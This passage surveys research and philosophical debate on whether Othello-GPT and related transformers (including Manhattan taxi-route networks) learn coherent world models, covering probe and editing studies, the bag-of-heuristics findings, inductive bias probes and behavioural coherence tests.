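The accounts so far treat understanding as something a system has to some degree or lacks. In *Large Language Models*, van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) instead ask when it is useful for people to say that a system understands. They mention the Othello result as evidence that models can recover facts their training data doesn't state, but their view of understanding doesn't depend on it.

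Van Dijk and colleagues start from the fact that nobody can observe another person's mental states. People attribute beliefs and desires to one another because doing so works. Someone who sees a woman running towards a bus stop supposes that she wants to catch the bus, and can predict that she will wave to the driver without knowing anything about her nerves and muscles. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. Van Dijk and colleagues think the same justification can apply to language models. A user who asks whether a chatbot knows how to do something, or decides that it has confused two people with the same name, is using a simple and effective way to deal with a complicated machine. Attributing mental states to a Mars rover is less useful, because engineers who want to land one do better with physics.

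Othello-GPT seems closer to the rover than to the chatbot. After researchers edit D3 in the worked position from white to black, saying that the network "thinks" D3 is black is convenient and correctly predicts that C2 will become unlikely and D6 likely. But saying that its record of D3 has changed gives the same prediction without mentioning thought. Saying that the network wants to win would be misleading, because the network trained on random games doesn't favour good moves. Users of a chatbot rarely have an equally precise description of its activations to use instead, and they have to deal with it in conversation anyway.

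Oddly, this approach means the same system might count as understanding for one group of people but not for another. Van Dijk and colleagues accept this. They say scientists may reasonably decline to attribute mental states to language models, because a scientific explanation also has to fit with other accepted theories, such as those linking mental states to brain activity. The two groups wouldn't be contradicting each other, since they have different purposes. Anyone who wanted to know whether Othello-GPT understands the game, regardless of what people find it useful to say, will feel that this changes the subject. But they have to explain what further fact they are asking about, and van Dijk and colleagues are right that critics of language models often don't.

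Other writers think the attribution itself is mistaken. In *LLMs don't know anything*, a letter replying to researchers who credit language models with a form of knowledge, Goddu, Noë and Thompson object to treating language models as agents instead of as models. If the objection also applies to Othello-GPT, the network is more like Wu's map than like a traveller who uses one. The comparison is imperfect, because a map doesn't find routes but Othello-GPT does work out legal moves. But an ordinary Othello program also works out legal moves, so this ability alone doesn't make the network an agent.

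### Facts, words and what the network lacks

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn that authors use words such as "understanding" in different ways and so risk talking past one another. Much of the disagreement over Othello-GPT is of this kind. Beckmann and Queloz would call the network's record of the board a form of understanding because it connects the facts of a position, while Gupta and Pruthi would say that human-level understanding also requires explanations. Both pairs could accept the same measurements, and no experiment on the network could decide between their uses of the word.

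The choice of word can still mislead people about what a network can do. Someone who hears that a network "understands Othello" may expect it to play well, adapt to a changed rule or explain its moves, because a person who understood the game could probably do all three. These are separate abilities, and researchers can test for each of them.

Some of the open questions about Othello-GPT are factual. One is whether it finds legal moves by a compact general method, which bears on whether it has what Beckmann and Queloz call principled understanding. Another is whether it can adjust to a new rule from examples in its input, which bears on the abilities that Wu distinguishes. A third is whether the network trained on championship games represents safe discs, or any other reason for preferring a move, which bears on the gap that Gupta and Pruthi describe.

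Other facts are hardly in dispute. The random-game network has no goal of winning, and Millière and Buckner find no evidence that it plans. It learned only one game, and it doesn't communicate with anyone. The accounts differ over how much these absences matter:

| Account | No goals | No other games | No communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beckmann and Queloz | Doesn't prevent it from understanding the state of the board | Limits the result to one closed world | Doesn't matter for tracking the board |
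| Gupta and Pruthi | Matters if understanding a game includes knowing why players choose their moves | Plays no part in their argument | Prevents it from giving explanations, which they use as a sign of understanding proofs |
| Wu | Doesn't affect its use of the board record | Leaves its ability to learn another game unproven | Doesn't affect its use of the board record |
| van Dijk and colleagues | Makes it pointless to attribute desires | Confines any useful attribution to Othello | Removes much of what makes such attributions useful for chatbots |
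| Bender and Koller | Matters less than the lack of any message to understand | Doesn't matter, since another game would only supply more form | Decisive, because understanding means recovering a speaker's intent |

Goldstein and Levinstein give the absence of goals more weight than most of these writers do, because they ask whether language models have minds. They argue that nearly every theory of belief and desire requires stable dispositions to act as well as internal representations. On such theories, Othello-GPT could represent the board perfectly and still have no beliefs about it. Attributing beliefs to a network that only ranks legal moves would explain little about its behavior, since none of its moves serves a goal.

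Researchers could remedy some of these absences by rewarding a network for winning or training it on several games at once. Communication is harder to add, because a move in Othello isn't normally a message to anyone. Bridge would work better. Its players bid partly to tell their partners about cards the partners can't see, so a network that inferred those cards from the bidding would have recovered some of what the players meant to convey.

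## One model of the game or many local rules

The editing experiments left open how Othello-GPT computes its record of the board and how it gets from that record to the legal moves. A person would use one general procedure for both, looking outward from a square along every line for a run of opposing discs that ends in one of the player's own. A network could instead rely on thousands of narrow rules that each concern a few squares. If it does, a critic can accept that the record exists and still deny that it is a world model in the sense that matters for understanding, since nothing in the network would correspond to the general rules of the game.

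### Tracing one rule

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) looked for local rules using Neel Nanda's linear probes, as part of a training programme he ran. They posted their results on LessWrong as an interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. Each layer of the network has an attention step, which copies information from earlier moves to the current one, followed by 2,048 neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the activations it receives, then adds a fixed pattern to them, scaled by that number. The probes show which squares the pattern affects in the network's record of the board.

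The study's working note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, follows one case. Early in one game, the probe assigns C4 roughly equal chances of being "mine" or "yours" after the first layer, and correctly classifies it as "yours" after the second. One neuron in the second layer accounts for about 37% of this change. It shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", and about 60% of its activity comes from the signal that A4 was the latest move. A simple rule about A4 therefore explains about 37% × 60% of the change, which the note puts at 20–25%.

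The rule makes sense on the board. A4 is on the top edge, so a disc placed there often traps a run of discs in the column below. Those discs become "yours" to the player about to move. But a disc on A4 can also trap others along the edge or a diagonal and leave the column alone. After checking 50 games, the note refines the rule:

If A4 was the latest move, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

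Suppose Black has just played A4. The table gives an example of each kind of case and the number of games in which it occurred.

| | Rule is right | Rule is wrong | Rule does not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B4** | White, flips to black | White, stays white | Empty |
| **C4** | White, flips to black | White, stays white | White |
| **D4** | Black | White | White |
| **Neuron** | Active | Active | Inactive |
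| **Games** | 37 | 7 | 6 |

In the seven games where the rule was wrong, the neuron pushed the record in the wrong direction and later layers corrected it. In six of them, the right answer appeared only in the fourth or fifth layer. According to the note, the neuron stays inactive when B4 is empty because a first-layer neuron, which becomes active if B4 hasn't appeared in the list before A4, suppresses the rule. The note doesn't trace the matching check for C4.

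This is a heuristic, a shortcut that is usually right. Lin and colleagues report that it doesn't carry over when the same arrangement of discs is shifted elsewhere on the board.

### How much the rules explain

Lin and colleagues also studied how the network gets from the board to the legal moves. Counting every combination of square, direction and number of trapped discs that makes a move legal gives 1,036 patterns. They found 610 neurons that were active almost exactly when one of a small group of patterns was present, with every pattern in the group making the same move legal. In the fifth to seventh layers, such neurons detected 75.2% of the patterns with a score above 0.99, on a scale that penalises both misses and false alarms. With a threshold of 0.9 and no restriction to single moves, the figure was 90.6%. (The total of 1,036 seems to include 76 patterns for the four centre squares,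 which are never empty, so the coverage of patterns that can matter may be a little higher.)

The researchers switched these neurons off to test whether they influence the model's predictions as well as detect patterns. In the middle layers, this lowered the probability of the associated move by only 1.5% on average and barely affected other squares. In the last layer, switching off a pattern neuron raised the probability of its move by 15%. Lin and colleagues think those neurons lower the probability of their moves because training on random games rewards giving every legal move the same probability.

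Some neurons responded mainly to how many moves the players had made. Corner moves are rarely legal early in a game and more often legal later, so the move number helps predict whether one is legal. If the network uses these neurons to predict legal moves, it relies partly on the kind of surface statistic that the board record was supposed to replace.

The study's title is more definite than its conclusion. Lin and colleagues present the bag of heuristics as their best guess and say they can't rule out that the network has also learned "a single succinct algorithm". They worked out only one colour rule in detail, and it explained at most a quarter of one change at one square. They also worry that Othello-GPT is much too large for its task, which gives it room to store many rules where a smaller network would need a more compact method.

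Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) extended the work with an automatic method in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. Two of them had also worked on the earlier study, so this isn't a fully independent check. For each neuron they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board that predicts how active the neuron will be. The trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer well, accounting for more than 70% of the variation in each one's activity. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced the well-described neurons in whole layers with their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed those neurons instead.

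A more targeted test by Singh and colleagues left more unexplained. For 48 squares away from the centre, they switched off the neurons for one line that makes a move legal. The move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases, compared with 8% of cases where a different line made the move legal. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe, but in most cases the network could still find the move in other ways. The researchers conclude that they have not found all the mechanisms.

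One of the missing mechanisms may be less local. Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, proposes that the attention steps copy the colour of each disc from the network's records at earlier moves. Maar calls this account a rough approximation, and takes the results as mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out readable rules. Copying colours forward is a sensible general strategy because most discs keep their colour from one move to the next, but the network must still work out which discs have flipped.

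### Mitchell's standard

Melanie Mitchell brought the study into the wider debate with two essays in February 2025. In the first, *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, she draws on several definitions to set a standard for world models. They should capture something causal about the world in an abstract or compressed form, rather than as a large set of statistical associations. They should also be relevant to what the system does and take little work to use.

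The essay borrows the computer scientist Jacob Andreas's ranking of models by the questions they can answer. A look-up table about the solar system can only be used to look up the facts stored in it. A map can show which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can also show the planets' relative positions next month. Only a simulator that includes gravity can predict how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier.

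The second essay applies this standard to Othello-GPT. Mitchell writes that if Lin and colleagues are right, the network's model is neither abstract nor efficient. It is less like an orrery than like Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions by adding circles to circles. Rules as specific as the one about A4, she argues, would be hard to adapt to a ten-by-ten board.

Othello-GPT could not process such a game without further training, because it has no tokens for the extra squares. But her point about abstraction still holds on the ordinary board. A person who understands why discs flip in column 4 doesn't need to learn it again for column 5, whereas the rule about A4 doesn't apply there.

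The charge of inefficiency is weaker. Mitchell explains efficiency as how easily a system can use the model to answer questions. A weighted sum of Othello-GPT's activations is enough to find the state of any square, and few records would be easier to use. The network produces this record in an untidy way, but that doesn't make the record harder to use, just as untidy gears don't make an orrery harder to read.

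Gary Marcus, another prominent critic, has not used the bag of heuristics in this way. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025), he treats Othello as an exception. He calls it the only solid result he has seen for a generative system that reliably maintains and uses a full model of even modest complexity, though he also describes that model as "alleged". His argument relies mainly on chess.

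### Testing how a network extrapolates

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish a general model from a set of task-specific rules without examining neurons. They reason that a scientist with a good theory can draw sensible conclusions from a little new data. Similarly, if a network has learned to represent an Othello game as a sequence of boards, a small amount of further training on a new task about boards should lead it to extrapolate from board to board. They call this test an inductive bias probe, where an inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some ways of extrapolating over others.

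For Othello, the researchers assigned each board a label of 0 or 1 at random. They gave a trained network 100 lists of moves with the labels of the resulting boards, fine-tuned it (trained it further) to predict the labels, and then tested it on other lists. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. Because the labels are random, there is no correct answer for a board missing from the sample, so the test compares the network's predictions with one another. Let φ(x) be the board that a list of moves x leads to, and let m(x) be the label that the fine-tuned network predicts for it. The two scores are based on

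respect = P(m(x) = m(x′) given φ(x) = φ(x′)),

distinction = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

A network should give the same label to lists that lead to the same board, which gives it a high score for respect, and should often give different labels to lists that lead to different boards, which gives it a high score for distinction. A network that predicted the label 1 for every list would score perfectly on respect and fail completely on distinction. Vafa and colleagues rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

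They tested a 12-layer transformer, the same general type of network as Othello-GPT but larger. Its top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. They also fine-tuned it on three more natural tasks that depend only on the board. The table compares it with a network of the same design that had not been trained on Othello games before the new tasks.

| Measure | No earlier training | Trained to predict moves |
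|---|---|---|
| Respect | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| Distinction | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Which colour has more discs | 75.4% correct | 95.6% correct |
| Which half of the board has more black discs | 85.5% correct | 96.5% correct |
| Which colour has more discs on the edges | 96.7% correct | 99.6% correct |

Learning to predict moves didn't make the network better at treating identical boards alike, and made it worse at telling different boards apart. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network doesn't use the board as its basis for new tasks. They suggest that it groups boards by their legal moves instead. To check, they divided the pairs of different boards by whether both boards had the same legal moves. The distinction score was 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different ones. Four other types of network showed a gap in the same direction.

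They also fine-tuned networks to predict the whole board. Many of the predicted boards were wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board, as if the networks had recovered "enough of" the board for their original task of predicting legal moves.

This is possible because many discs have no effect on the next move, especially late in a game. Suppose the corner H8 is the only empty square. Whether a player can move there depends on the 21 discs in its row, column and diagonal, and the colours of the other 42 don't matter. Early in a game, an error in one disc is more likely to change the legal moves. In the worked position after E3 and D3, recording any one of the six discs as the wrong colour would change the list.

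Othello-GPT's excellent probe results are also compatible with imperfect boards. Each board has 64 squares, so an accuracy of 99.6% per square still means about one wrong square for every four boards.

The scores for the random labels are hard to interpret because the sample was narrow. Every list came from the first ten moves of a game, and all the full lists were reorderings of the same moves. This precaution kept a network from scoring well just by noticing that two lists contained the same moves, but it limited the variety of the sample. The boards also resemble one another. A learner that relied entirely on the board might still give similar boards the same label, which would lower its distinction score. Boards with the same legal moves are probably more alike in other ways too, which could explain part of the gap between the two groups. The respect score doesn't have this problem, because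 a fine-tuned network that relied only on the board would always give the same label to two lists leading to the same board.

The results on the three natural tasks support the opposite conclusion. One task is to tell which colour has more discs, so every disc counts equally, whether or not it affects a legal move. Training on moves raised accuracy on this task by about 20 percentage points. A network that had kept only the list of legal moves would probably have gained much less. The results fit a network that records most of the board, prioritises the squares it needs, and retains information about the order of the moves.

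Vafa and colleagues found a starker version of the same failure in physics. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. The formulas that best fitted its answers were nonsensical and differed from one sample of solar systems to the next. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities did recover Newton's law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) found that the outcome depends on how much history the network receives. A modified network fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, when it received long histories, but learned a Newtonian model when it received only the two latest observations. Researchers who fail to find one particular model in a network therefore can't conclude that it has no model, or that the same kind of network couldn't learn the one they were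 looking for.

### Whether local rules can add up to a model

In a comment on the bag-of-heuristics study, a reader pointed out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also runs on a processor as a long series of local checks. If a machine carried out all the checks at once, an observer might mistake them for unrelated rules. The reader considered them an algorithm because a short description can generate the whole list.

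This idea suggests that "bag of heuristics" is a better description of how Othello-GPT works out the board than of how it uses the board. The rule of Othello is itself a very short description of the 1,036 patterns that make moves legal. One would expect a correct program that checks every line at once to have neurons that each detect a few of these patterns. The rule about A4, however, doesn't follow from the rules of Othello, which don't require B4 and C4 to flip whenever both are occupied. The network needs other rules to correct the resulting mistakes.

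The network may have to use heuristics because of its design. Another commenter explained why a transformer can't take the finished board from the previous move and update it. When the network processes a move, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed for the moves before it. If a board is complete only after the fifth layer, the first five layers can't use it to compute the next board. The network has to combine partly computed boards instead, and rules that are usually right and can be corrected later are a reasonable way to do that. This explains why the network might use heuristics, but they still aren't a general procedure.

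Defenders can also argue that training a network only to predict legal moves doesn't encourage it to represent more of the board than that task requires. On this view, the wrong boards in Vafa and colleagues' experiment show an efficient model of the task instead of a failed model of the game. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found only partial support for this in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. They trained a transformer on random Othello games and used linear probes to compare squares that affect the next legal moves with squares that don't. The probes read the relevant squares more accurately, and the gap grew in deeper layers, but they still read the irrelevant squares better than chance.

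Rofin and colleagues then traced which parts of the training had produced these records. Errors in predicting the very next move contributed nothing measurable to the record of irrelevant squares, but two other sources contributed to it. First, later predictions use the activations for earlier moves, so training rewards storing information that will be useful later, such as the state of a disc that doesn't matter now but may matter in ten moves. Second, the network uses the same parameters at every point in a game, so a method it learns for one position carries over to positions where it isn't needed. Their results explain why the board record is uneven and why it covers more than the legal moves.

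Mitchell thinks humans probably also solve problems with a mixture of abstract models and heuristics, so the presence of heuristics alone can't rule out understanding. She suspects limited memory and energy force people to form more general models, whereas a large network can store an enormous number of specific rules. A person whose shortcut fails can also go back to the rule of the game and check each line. Researchers have found no such fallback in Othello-GPT, although Lin and colleagues' caveat means one could still exist.

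Networks can learn more than heuristics in some games. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the network of a leading chess engine represents good future moves and that, in some positions, its choice of move depends on these representations. Unlike Othello-GPT, that network receives the board directly and learns to choose strong moves.

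*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* proposes a middle position called fractured understanding. On this account, understanding comes in degrees, and a system has some understanding if its internal model supports reliable predictions and captures real regularities more compactly than a list would. Skill spread over many locally reliable fragments can count, though it falls short of the unified understanding that scientists aim for. Othello-GPT has roughly 16,000 neurons, which is few compared with the 20 million games it trained on, but a student's Othello program would be far more compact. Fractured understanding seems the fairest description of the evidence, if one accepts that a system can understand without an explicit general rule.

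### What would separate the two descriptions

Knowing whether the local rules fit together would help more than finding more examples of them. More examples won't settle the question, because a general procedure carried out in parallel would also contain local checks. If researchers could write a short program that generated most of the neurons' rules for every part of the board, the network would have something close to one procedure. If the rules for column 4 and column 5 differed in arbitrary ways, the network would be better described as a bag of separate rules. The rule about A4 favours the second description, but it is only one rule.

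Experiments that change the game can test whether the board record is separate from the rules that use it. Chawla and colleagues trained networks on standard Othello mixed with a variant in which the same moves lead to different boards. Edits based on the variant's board changed the predictions for standard Othello about as well as edits based on the standard board. The networks therefore seem to use one shared record for both games, which is more organisation than a loose collection of rules would need. The rules for updating that record may still not be general.

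Cao and colleagues found another sign of organisation. After the network receives an illegal move, linear probes can detect that it was illegal and distinguish a move to an occupied square from one that traps nothing or is out of turn. A general signal for each type of violation would fit a network that had learned the rules themselves, but many local detectors could also produce such a signal together. Cao and colleagues leave to future work whether changing the signal would change the network's predictions.

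The network's mistakes could also help show whether it uses local rules or a general procedure. Local rules should fail most often in rare arrangements, where training provided few examples to correct them. A general procedure that needs more layers than the network has should fail when one flip depends on a long chain of earlier ones, however common the arrangement is. The network is known to be weak in late positions and just after a forfeited turn, but this doesn't distinguish between the explanations, because late positions tend to be both rare and the result of many flips. Researchers would need to compare positions that have similar histories of flips but differ in rarity.

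Li and colleagues withheld only an opening from the training games. A more decisive experiment would withhold captures along one line. Researchers could remove every game in which a disc on A4 traps discs below it in the same column, then test the trained network on those captures. A network with a general procedure could apply what it had learned from other lines, while one that had learned separate rules for each place would have had no examples from which to learn this rule.

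## Behavioural tests of whether a learned world model is coherent

Withholding captures along one line would test a network by its moves alone, without probes or edits. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces two general tests that also use only a model's outputs. They count a model as coherent if it treats histories alike when they lead to the same state and differently when they don't. One network, the Othello-GPT trained on random games, passed both tests almost perfectly, though some press coverage presented the paper's results as proof that AI understands nothing.

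### States and their continuations

The tests apply to any world that works as a deterministic finite automaton, an abstract machine with a finite number of states and a fixed rule that gives the next state for every combination of a state and a token. In Othello, a state is a board together with the player whose turn it is, and a token is a move. An illegal move leads to a "reject" state that the machine can never leave. Othello has an enormous but finite number of states.

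Let W(q) be the set of all legal continuations from state q, including long ones, and let M(s) be the set of continuations that a model can generate after a history s. The model has recovered the world if

M(s) = W(q) for every state q and every history s that leads to q.

A real network gives every token at least a tiny probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a token as allowed only if its probability is above a threshold, normally 1%.

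They prove that a model meets this condition exactly when it allows all the legal next tokens, and no others, after every history. The proof covers only perfect accuracy, so it doesn't justify testing an imperfect network one move at a time, as Li and colleagues did when they checked whether Othello-GPT's top choice was legal. A model can choose legal moves almost perfectly without having learned anything about the world.

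Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns. It resembles Connect 4, except that nobody wins and play continues until the grid is full. The only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column. Now consider a "model" that ignores the game and gives each column a probability of one seventh every time. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, each can hold any number from 0 to 1,000, and only one of those 1,001 possibilities makes it full. The share of states in which no column is full is therefore

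(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 99.3%.

Any move the model makes in those states is legal, so it scores over 99% without any information about the grid.

Longer continuations can distinguish states that the next move alone can't. Suppose the first column holds 997 discs in one grid and 998 in another, and the other columns are nearly empty. Every next move is legal in both grids, but dropping three discs in a row into the first column is legal only in the first grid. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that some continuation will separate any two states of an automaton that has no redundant states. In Othello, two boards that differ only in discs that can't affect any later move count as the same state, so a network could stop recording those discs without doing worse on these tests.

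### The compression and distinction tests

The compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state. For example, the Othello openings C5 C6 D6 and D6 C6 C5 both leave black discs on C5, D4, D5, D6 and E5 and white discs on C6 and E4, and White can then play only C4 or E6. A network that tracks the board should allow the same continuations after either opening.

Vafa and colleagues can't check every possible game, so they have the network generate 30 complete continuations of the first history in a pair. They then check whether the network also allows every token of those continuations after the second history. If any token's probability falls below the threshold, the pair fails. The compression score is essentially the share of pairs that pass.

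The model that gives every column one seventh would score perfectly here, because it treats all histories alike. The distinction test catches it by using histories s₁ and s₂ that lead to different states, q₁ and q₂. The "boundary" between two states is the set of minimal continuations that are legal from the first but not from the second, such as the three discs in the example above. The model has a boundary of its own, made up of the minimal continuations that it allows after s₁ but not after s₂. The test gives two scores:

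recall = the share of the true boundary that lies in M(s₁) but not in M(s₂),

precision = the share of the model's boundary that lies in W(q₁) but not in W(q₂).

Recall is low if the model misses real differences between states, and precision is low if it draws distinctions that don't exist. The one-seventh model has a recall of zero.

### The two Othello networks

Vafa and colleagues ran the tests on the networks that Li and colleagues had released, with 1,000 samples for each test:

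| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A score of 0.98 is hard to reach, because one disagreement is enough to fail a pair and thirty complete games contain well over a thousand moves. However, the test covers a limited range of starting points. The researchers simulated 1,000 random games and used boards that at least two of the games had reached by different routes. Random games soon stop sharing boards, so nearly all the pairs must have been openings.

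The researchers also forced the networks off course. While a network generated a game, they sometimes replaced its move with another legal one, chosen either at random or because the network rated it least likely. The table gives the share of games that remained legal throughout:

| Chance of a forced move at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship network, random replacement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
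| Championship network, least likely replacement | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random-game network, random replacement | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random-game network, least likely replacement | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Very little disturbance made the championship network produce illegal moves. With a 1% chance of a forced move at each turn, roughly a third of its games included an illegal move. At that rate, about 45% of 60-move games contain at least one forced move, so most games with even one probably ended in an illegal move. Without forced moves, the network generated only legal games, presumably because it stayed in lines that experts play.

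The compression score of 0.00 for the network trained to predict expert moves is harder to interpret. This network should give a legal but foolish move a very low probability. If that probability is just above 1% after one history and just below 1% after another, the pair fails the test, though the network may represent the same board both times. Two move orders for the same opening may also be popular with different kinds of player, in which case a good predictor of human play should predict different replies. The forced moves are better evidence against a coherent world model, since an illegal move is a mistake in any style of play. The probe results are also evidence against one, since even two-layer probes misread about six squares per board in this network.

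The paper therefore doesn't count against the network behind the best-known Othello result. Vafa and colleagues write that the network trained on synthetic games recovers the true world model. The coverage made this easy to miss. MIT's own news article, *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), mentions well below the headline that one network formed a coherent world model of Othello. The headline of PC Gamer's *New MIT study shows what you already knew about AI* ends with "it doesn't actually understand anything". The MIT article also describes a transformer choosing legal moves in Connect 4 without understanding the rules, but the paper's example is the imaginary one-seventh model, not a transformer.

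### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Most of the paper is about a different world, the streets of Manhattan, which Vafa and colleagues represent as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each taxi ride is a sequence consisting of an origin and a destination followed by compass directions such as "N" or "SW". The state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination.

They trained networks on three collections of rides. One used the shortest path between each pickup and drop-off point in real taxi records. Another used shortest paths after adding imaginary traffic delays. The third used random walks through the streets. The first two columns of results below come from older kinds of test, and the rest from the new ones:

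| Training rides | Top choice is a legal turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with delays | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three networks do very well on the older measures. The shortest-path network even found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places, but it failed the compression test 90% of the time. The random-walk network failed that test half the time, although it could tell different states apart almost perfectly.

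The researchers then reconstructed the map implied by each network's rides. They started with the real intersections and used real streets wherever possible, adding an imaginary street only when a ride made an impossible turn. For the random-walk network, the resulting map was a tangle, with streets labelled north-west that ran east and flyovers that crossed whole neighbourhoods. To check whether occasional random errors could explain this, they randomly corrupted correct rides at the network's error rate. The map reconstructed from those rides was much closer to the real one.

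Forced detours hurt the networks to very different degrees. When a random legal turn replaced 1% of the shortest-path network's turns, the share of valid rides fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% it fell to 8%. The random-walk network still completed 97% of rides validly when half its turns were forced, and 74% when three quarters were. (In the MIT article, Vafa describes a similar drop at 1% as the effect of closing 1% of the streets. In the paper's experiment no street closes, and the 1% is the chance of a forced turn at each step.)

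The compression scores depend heavily on the threshold. In a smaller set of trials, the random-walk network scored 0.16 with a threshold of 10%, 0.46 with 1%, 0.79 with 0.01% and 0.99 with 0.0001%. At the lowest threshold its distinction recall fell to 0.11, and Vafa and colleagues correctly conclude that no threshold makes the network coherent. But at 0.01% its distinction scores were still 1.00 and 0.97, so a network that looks about half incoherent at the standard 1% threshold looks about one fifth incoherent at another reasonable one.

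Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call the threshold "ad hoc" and propose a test without one. An opponent plays legal chess moves chosen to provoke an illegal reply, and a single illegal reply proves that the network has not fully learned the rules. Every chess network they tested made an illegal move, including some whose top choice was legal more than 99.9% of the time in ordinary games. This standard is much stricter than what people usually mean when they say that a network has a world model.

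### Why random data teaches more

In both worlds, the network trained on random data did best. In the MIT article, Vafa attributes this to random players making the bad moves that champions avoid, so that their games cover the full range of what the rules permit. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of randomness, because the random collections were also much larger, with 91 million random walks compared with 2.9 million shortest paths. The shortest-path network was also much smaller than the random-walk one.

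*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) held network size and the amount of data constant. Each network was trained on a million four-by-four grids, with new place names for each grid. One network learned to predict the steps of random walks, while another learned to produce shortest paths after receiving a walk that visited every place once.

To find out when each network had computed its position, the researchers erased its activations for all past directions at a chosen layer. On all but the simplest routes, the random-walk network failed when they did this in the early layers but succeeded every time from the eighth layer on. By then it had apparently combined the directions into a position and no longer needed them. The shortest-path network depended on the directions through all twelve layers. The tasks differed in more than randomness, but the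 result makes it less likely that quantity alone explains the pattern in Othello and Manhattan.

### Inside the random-walk network

The half-failed compression test leaves two possibilities. The random-walk network may have learned a faulty map, or it may have learned a good one and used it unreliably. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same network to find out. (Beckmann and Queloz are also the authors of the account of three kinds of understanding.)

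For each intersection, they averaged the network's activations over many visits and subtracted the average for all intersections. The result is a direction that represents that intersection. They could locate a taxi on a new ride by finding the closest match. At the best layer, 99.6% of intersections could be identified correctly on at least 90% of visits. This result alone adds little, because the 2024 probe had already identified the right intersection 99% of the time.

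The edits are more informative. When a taxi was one turn away from its destination, the researchers changed the encoded position to a different intersection, also one turn away but on another side, and checked whether the network predicted the turn that would be right from there. For 94.0% of the intersections they could test, it did so in more than half of the trials. In a set of 200 trials, the network predicted that turn 93% of the time after the edit, never without it, and 8% of the time after an edit with a random intersection's direction.

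The network also encodes which streets lead where. Linear probes on its activations during a ride could predict the intersection that each legal turn would lead to, with 89.2% accuracy at intersections withheld from the probes' training. The network's ability to follow the streets is partly separate from its ability to head for a destination, whose compass bearing it also represents. When the researchers erased this bearing, the taxi still made legal turns more than 99% of the time, but on the longest trips it reached its destination 23% of the time instead of 94%.

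In chess, by contrast, Balogh and Jelasity found little connection between the board that a probe read from a network and the moves the network predicted. One possible reason is that they read the board from the last layer. Researchers studying the taxi network could read the position best at layer 18 of 48 and edit it most effectively at layer 11. A network may use a representation in its middle layers that only partly remains by the last layer.

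### How a good map produces illegal turns

Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal turns to how the network stores its intersections. It fits over 4,500 directions into activations of 1,600 numbers, and most of the variation among those directions lies in only 244 dimensions. The directions must therefore overlap, so a signal for one intersection is also a weaker signal for others.

A short calculation shows how this leads to mistakes. Let a be the strength of the signal along the direction of the true intersection, and let c be the cosine of the angle between that direction and a wrong one. The wrong intersection automatically receives a signal of a × c. If other activity adds n along the wrong direction, the wrong intersection comes out ahead when

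a × c + n > a, or equivalently n > a(1 − c).

With c = 0.65, a signal of strength 360, which is typical of harmless slips, withstands interference of up to 126, while a signal of 171, which is typical of the worst failures, withstands only up to 60. In the worst failures, however, the winning intersection usually has little overlap with the true one.

The signal becomes especially weak when the taxi has already made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 turns from its destination. Such states make up 0.1% of those in ordinary training rides. They are much more common in the rides used to draw the tangled map, because Vafa and colleagues chose origins and destinations that were typically 32 turns apart, compared with 9 in training. More than half of the illegal turns happened in these states.

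The same explanation applies to the compression test. In a sample of 146 pairs of histories, the researchers found the correct shared intersection encoded at the end of both histories in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The errors therefore arose later, somewhere in the 30 long continuations, and not because the network represented one intersection as two.

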